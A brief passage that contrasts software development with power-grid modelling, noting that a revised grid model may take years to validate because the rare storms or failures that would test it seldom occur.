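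These advantages apply mainly to software. A team can revise its model of a power grid just as quickly, but it may have to wait years for the rare storm or equipment failure that would show whether the revision was right.
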